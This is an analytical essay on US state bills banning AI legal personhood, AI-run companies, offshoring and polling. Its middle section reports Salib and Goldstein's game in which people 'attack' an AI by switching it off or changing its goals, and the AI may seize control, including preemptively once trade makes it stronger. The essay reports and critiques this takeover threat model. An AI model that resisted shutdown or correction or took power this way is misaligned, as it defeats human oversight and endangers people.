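The scope of Tennessee's law is uncertain. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), the law excludes AI from the state's definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". If it does only this, an AI system could still be a juristic person. AI Frontiers, however, interprets the law as a full ban on legal personhood for AI.

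Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* comes closest to compulsory ownership. Under the bill, an AI system could not own property, marry, or be an officer, director or manager of a company. The owner or user would be responsible for harm, and would have to supervise any system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or safety. Owners and developers would have to report serious accidents promptly. Calling a system "aligned" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability. Victims could also pursue a parent company that had deliberately underfunded its AI subsidiary.

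The bill is loosely drafted in important places. It defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" the system. This makes it hard for a system to have no owner, but it would make both the paint maker and the developer owners of the freight agent. The $400,000 that the agent earned would belong to whoever was responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation", so both firms could claim it. An owner could also be a company, so the bill would not guarantee that a human being ultimately owned the system.

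The technology industry group TechNet opposed the bill at its third committee hearing, in November 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI had supported it at an earlier hearing. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026.

Other states have considered both models. A second Missouri bill, the House's *HB 2286*, follows Utah's list almost word for word. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill had not become law by September. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would" (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). In Kentucky, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, proposed a law aimed at people who use AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

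### Would a ban on personhood stop an AI system from running a company?

The four enacted bans would probably not stop an AI system from running an ordinary company. AI Frontiers points out that they do not address whether a non-person can run one. If the paint maker set up an LLC in Utah and let the freight agent make all its decisions, the legal person would be the LLC, which Utah already recognises, and no official would have granted the agent any legal status.

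The bans may have a small indirect effect. LLC statutes generally require a manager to be a person, and a ban prevents a judge from interpreting "person" to include software. But Bayern's method never makes the software a manager, so a founder in Idaho could still try it. Whether it worked would depend on the state's LLC law, not its personhood ban.

Ohio's bill would do more, because it would void the appointment of an AI system as a manager or to a "similar role". It would rule out an Ohio version of Delaware's AI company, but it might not cover an LLC whose human manager had agreed to follow every instruction from the software. A court could decide that the software had a "similar role", but the bill does not define the term.

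A company formed in another state would present an even harder case. Courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to decide who manages it. If an AI company from Delaware bought freight services in Columbus, an Ohio judge would have to choose between Delaware's rule and Ohio's, and the bill contains no instruction on this. Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

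A legislature that wants people to stay in charge would therefore do better to regulate companies than to define who counts as a legal person. It could require every company to name a human who has the information and authority to overrule its AI systems, and make that human liable for failing to use that information and authority. Such a law would work whether or not the state had banned AI personhood.

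Some critics of the bans think they are too broad. The bans stop judges from giving an AI system even a narrow legal status designed to make it pay for harm. AI Frontiers would prefer specific prohibitions, such as on AI voting or AI-human marriage. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. The paper recommends that the bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review.

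An expiry date for the bans would be sensible but less important than it sounds. The bans are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal, although The Regulatory Review describes them as closing the question permanently. An expiry date would mainly force legislators to reconsider the question when they might prefer not to.

### Would property give AI systems a reason to cooperate?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. They worry that people and powerful AI systems with different goals may each have reason to attack first, and they model this as a game. Their argument does not rely on AI systems having feelings.

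In the game, people can leave an AI system alone or attack it by switching it off or changing its goals. The system can leave people alone or try to take control from them. The numbers in the table are illustrative, with the people's result first and the AI system's second.

| | AI system leaves people alone | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave it alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

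If the AI system stays peaceful, people get 5 points by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If it attacks, they get 1 point by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. People therefore do better by attacking in either case. The AI system faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 from peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Each side would gain by breaking a bare promise of peace, so Salib and Goldstein propose trade instead. An AI system might design medicines in exchange for computing power, but only if it could keep that computing power and sue a customer who refused to provide it. The two sides could begin with small deals, so neither would lose much if the other cheated. A side that attacked would then lose all future deals.

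Suppose trade is worth 4 points to each side as long as both keep the peace. Peace is now worth 7 points to each, while a surprise attack is still worth only 5, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better to strike, because it gets 1 point instead of 0. In this version of the game, property rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it.

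Compulsory human ownership would prevent this kind of bargain. If Maria owned the system and could take whatever it earned, the system would gain nothing from trade and would be back in the first game. A law cannot easily guarantee both that people own every AI system and that AI systems have wealth of their own to lose.

The argument assumes that the AI system has lasting goals and thinks about the long term. It also assumes that each side acts as a single unit, though in reality one government or one group of copies could start a conflict that the rest did not want. Finally, it assumes that people will continue to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein support this last assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But those gains may be small, and the stronger party may still prefer to take the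 weaker one's land and electricity.

The most serious objection is that trade would change the balance of power. Each deal leaves the AI system richer and better able to win a fight. If an attack became worth 10 points to it after several years, 7 points from continued peace would no longer be enough to prevent one. People who foresaw this might attack a year earlier, and an AI system that expected that might attack earlier still. The prospect of future trade keeps the peace only if neither side expects to become strong enough to do without trade.

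Governments could try to keep the balance steady. Arbel and colleagues, who include Salib and Goldstein, suggest tying the size of AI-run companies to their record and making developers vary their training methods so that AI systems do not all end up with the same goals. Both measures would help, but they require governments to stay in control, which the argument is supposed to secure. According to AI Frontiers, which is sympathetic to the argument, much more work is needed to establish when legal incentives would influence an AI system at all.

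### Would a ban send the business abroad?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that if American law does not accommodate AI-run companies, the companies will operate from elsewhere. They can point to President Milei's plan for AI-run companies in Argentina (Landymore 2026, *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI*) and to the Marshall Islands, which already lets blockchain organisations register. LoPucki likewise expects governments to compete for this business by relaxing their rules.

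A company that registers abroad still needs customers, banks and courts where it does business, and governments can set conditions on access to all of these. Since 2001, the United States has barred its banks from holding accounts for most foreign banks that have no physical presence anywhere. A similar rule could require any company that wants an American bank account to name a human with real control over the company. Hoel and Aguirre make a similar proposal, which uses anti-money-laundering standards.

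Such a rule would be harder to enforce against AI-run companies. A bank can check whether another bank has an office and staff, but it cannot easily tell whether a company's director makes the decisions or just signs what an AI system sends him. The rule would work best on firms that have a reputation to protect.

Delaware's alternative has the same limitation. Offering a supervised form of American company might attract respectable firms that would otherwise go to Buenos Aires, but not firms that want to avoid supervision. The argument that firms will go offshore is therefore a reason to offer careful firms a workable legal form, but not to make that form lenient.

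### What voters think

Most American voters seem to favour human control of AI. In the June 2026 Center Square / Noble Predictive Insights Voters' Voice Poll of registered voters, 77 per cent said that AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans. Only 11 per cent said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), an article for the Future of Life Institute that argues against AI personhood, reports these figures but paraphrases the two answers and does not give the exact question or sample size.

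Opposition to AI personhood also comes from both the left and the right. *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, treats corporate personhood as a warning, arguing that it helps the rich escape accountability. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, warns that courts could extend personhood to AI by analogy with companies or animals.

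Small changes in wording could not explain the gap between 77 and 11 per cent. But the poll is a poor guide to what voters think of Delaware's plan, because neither of the two answers covers it. Somebody could believe that AI should always be a tool and still be content for it to manage a human-owned company. Others might object strongly to an AI manager even though the law did not call it a person.
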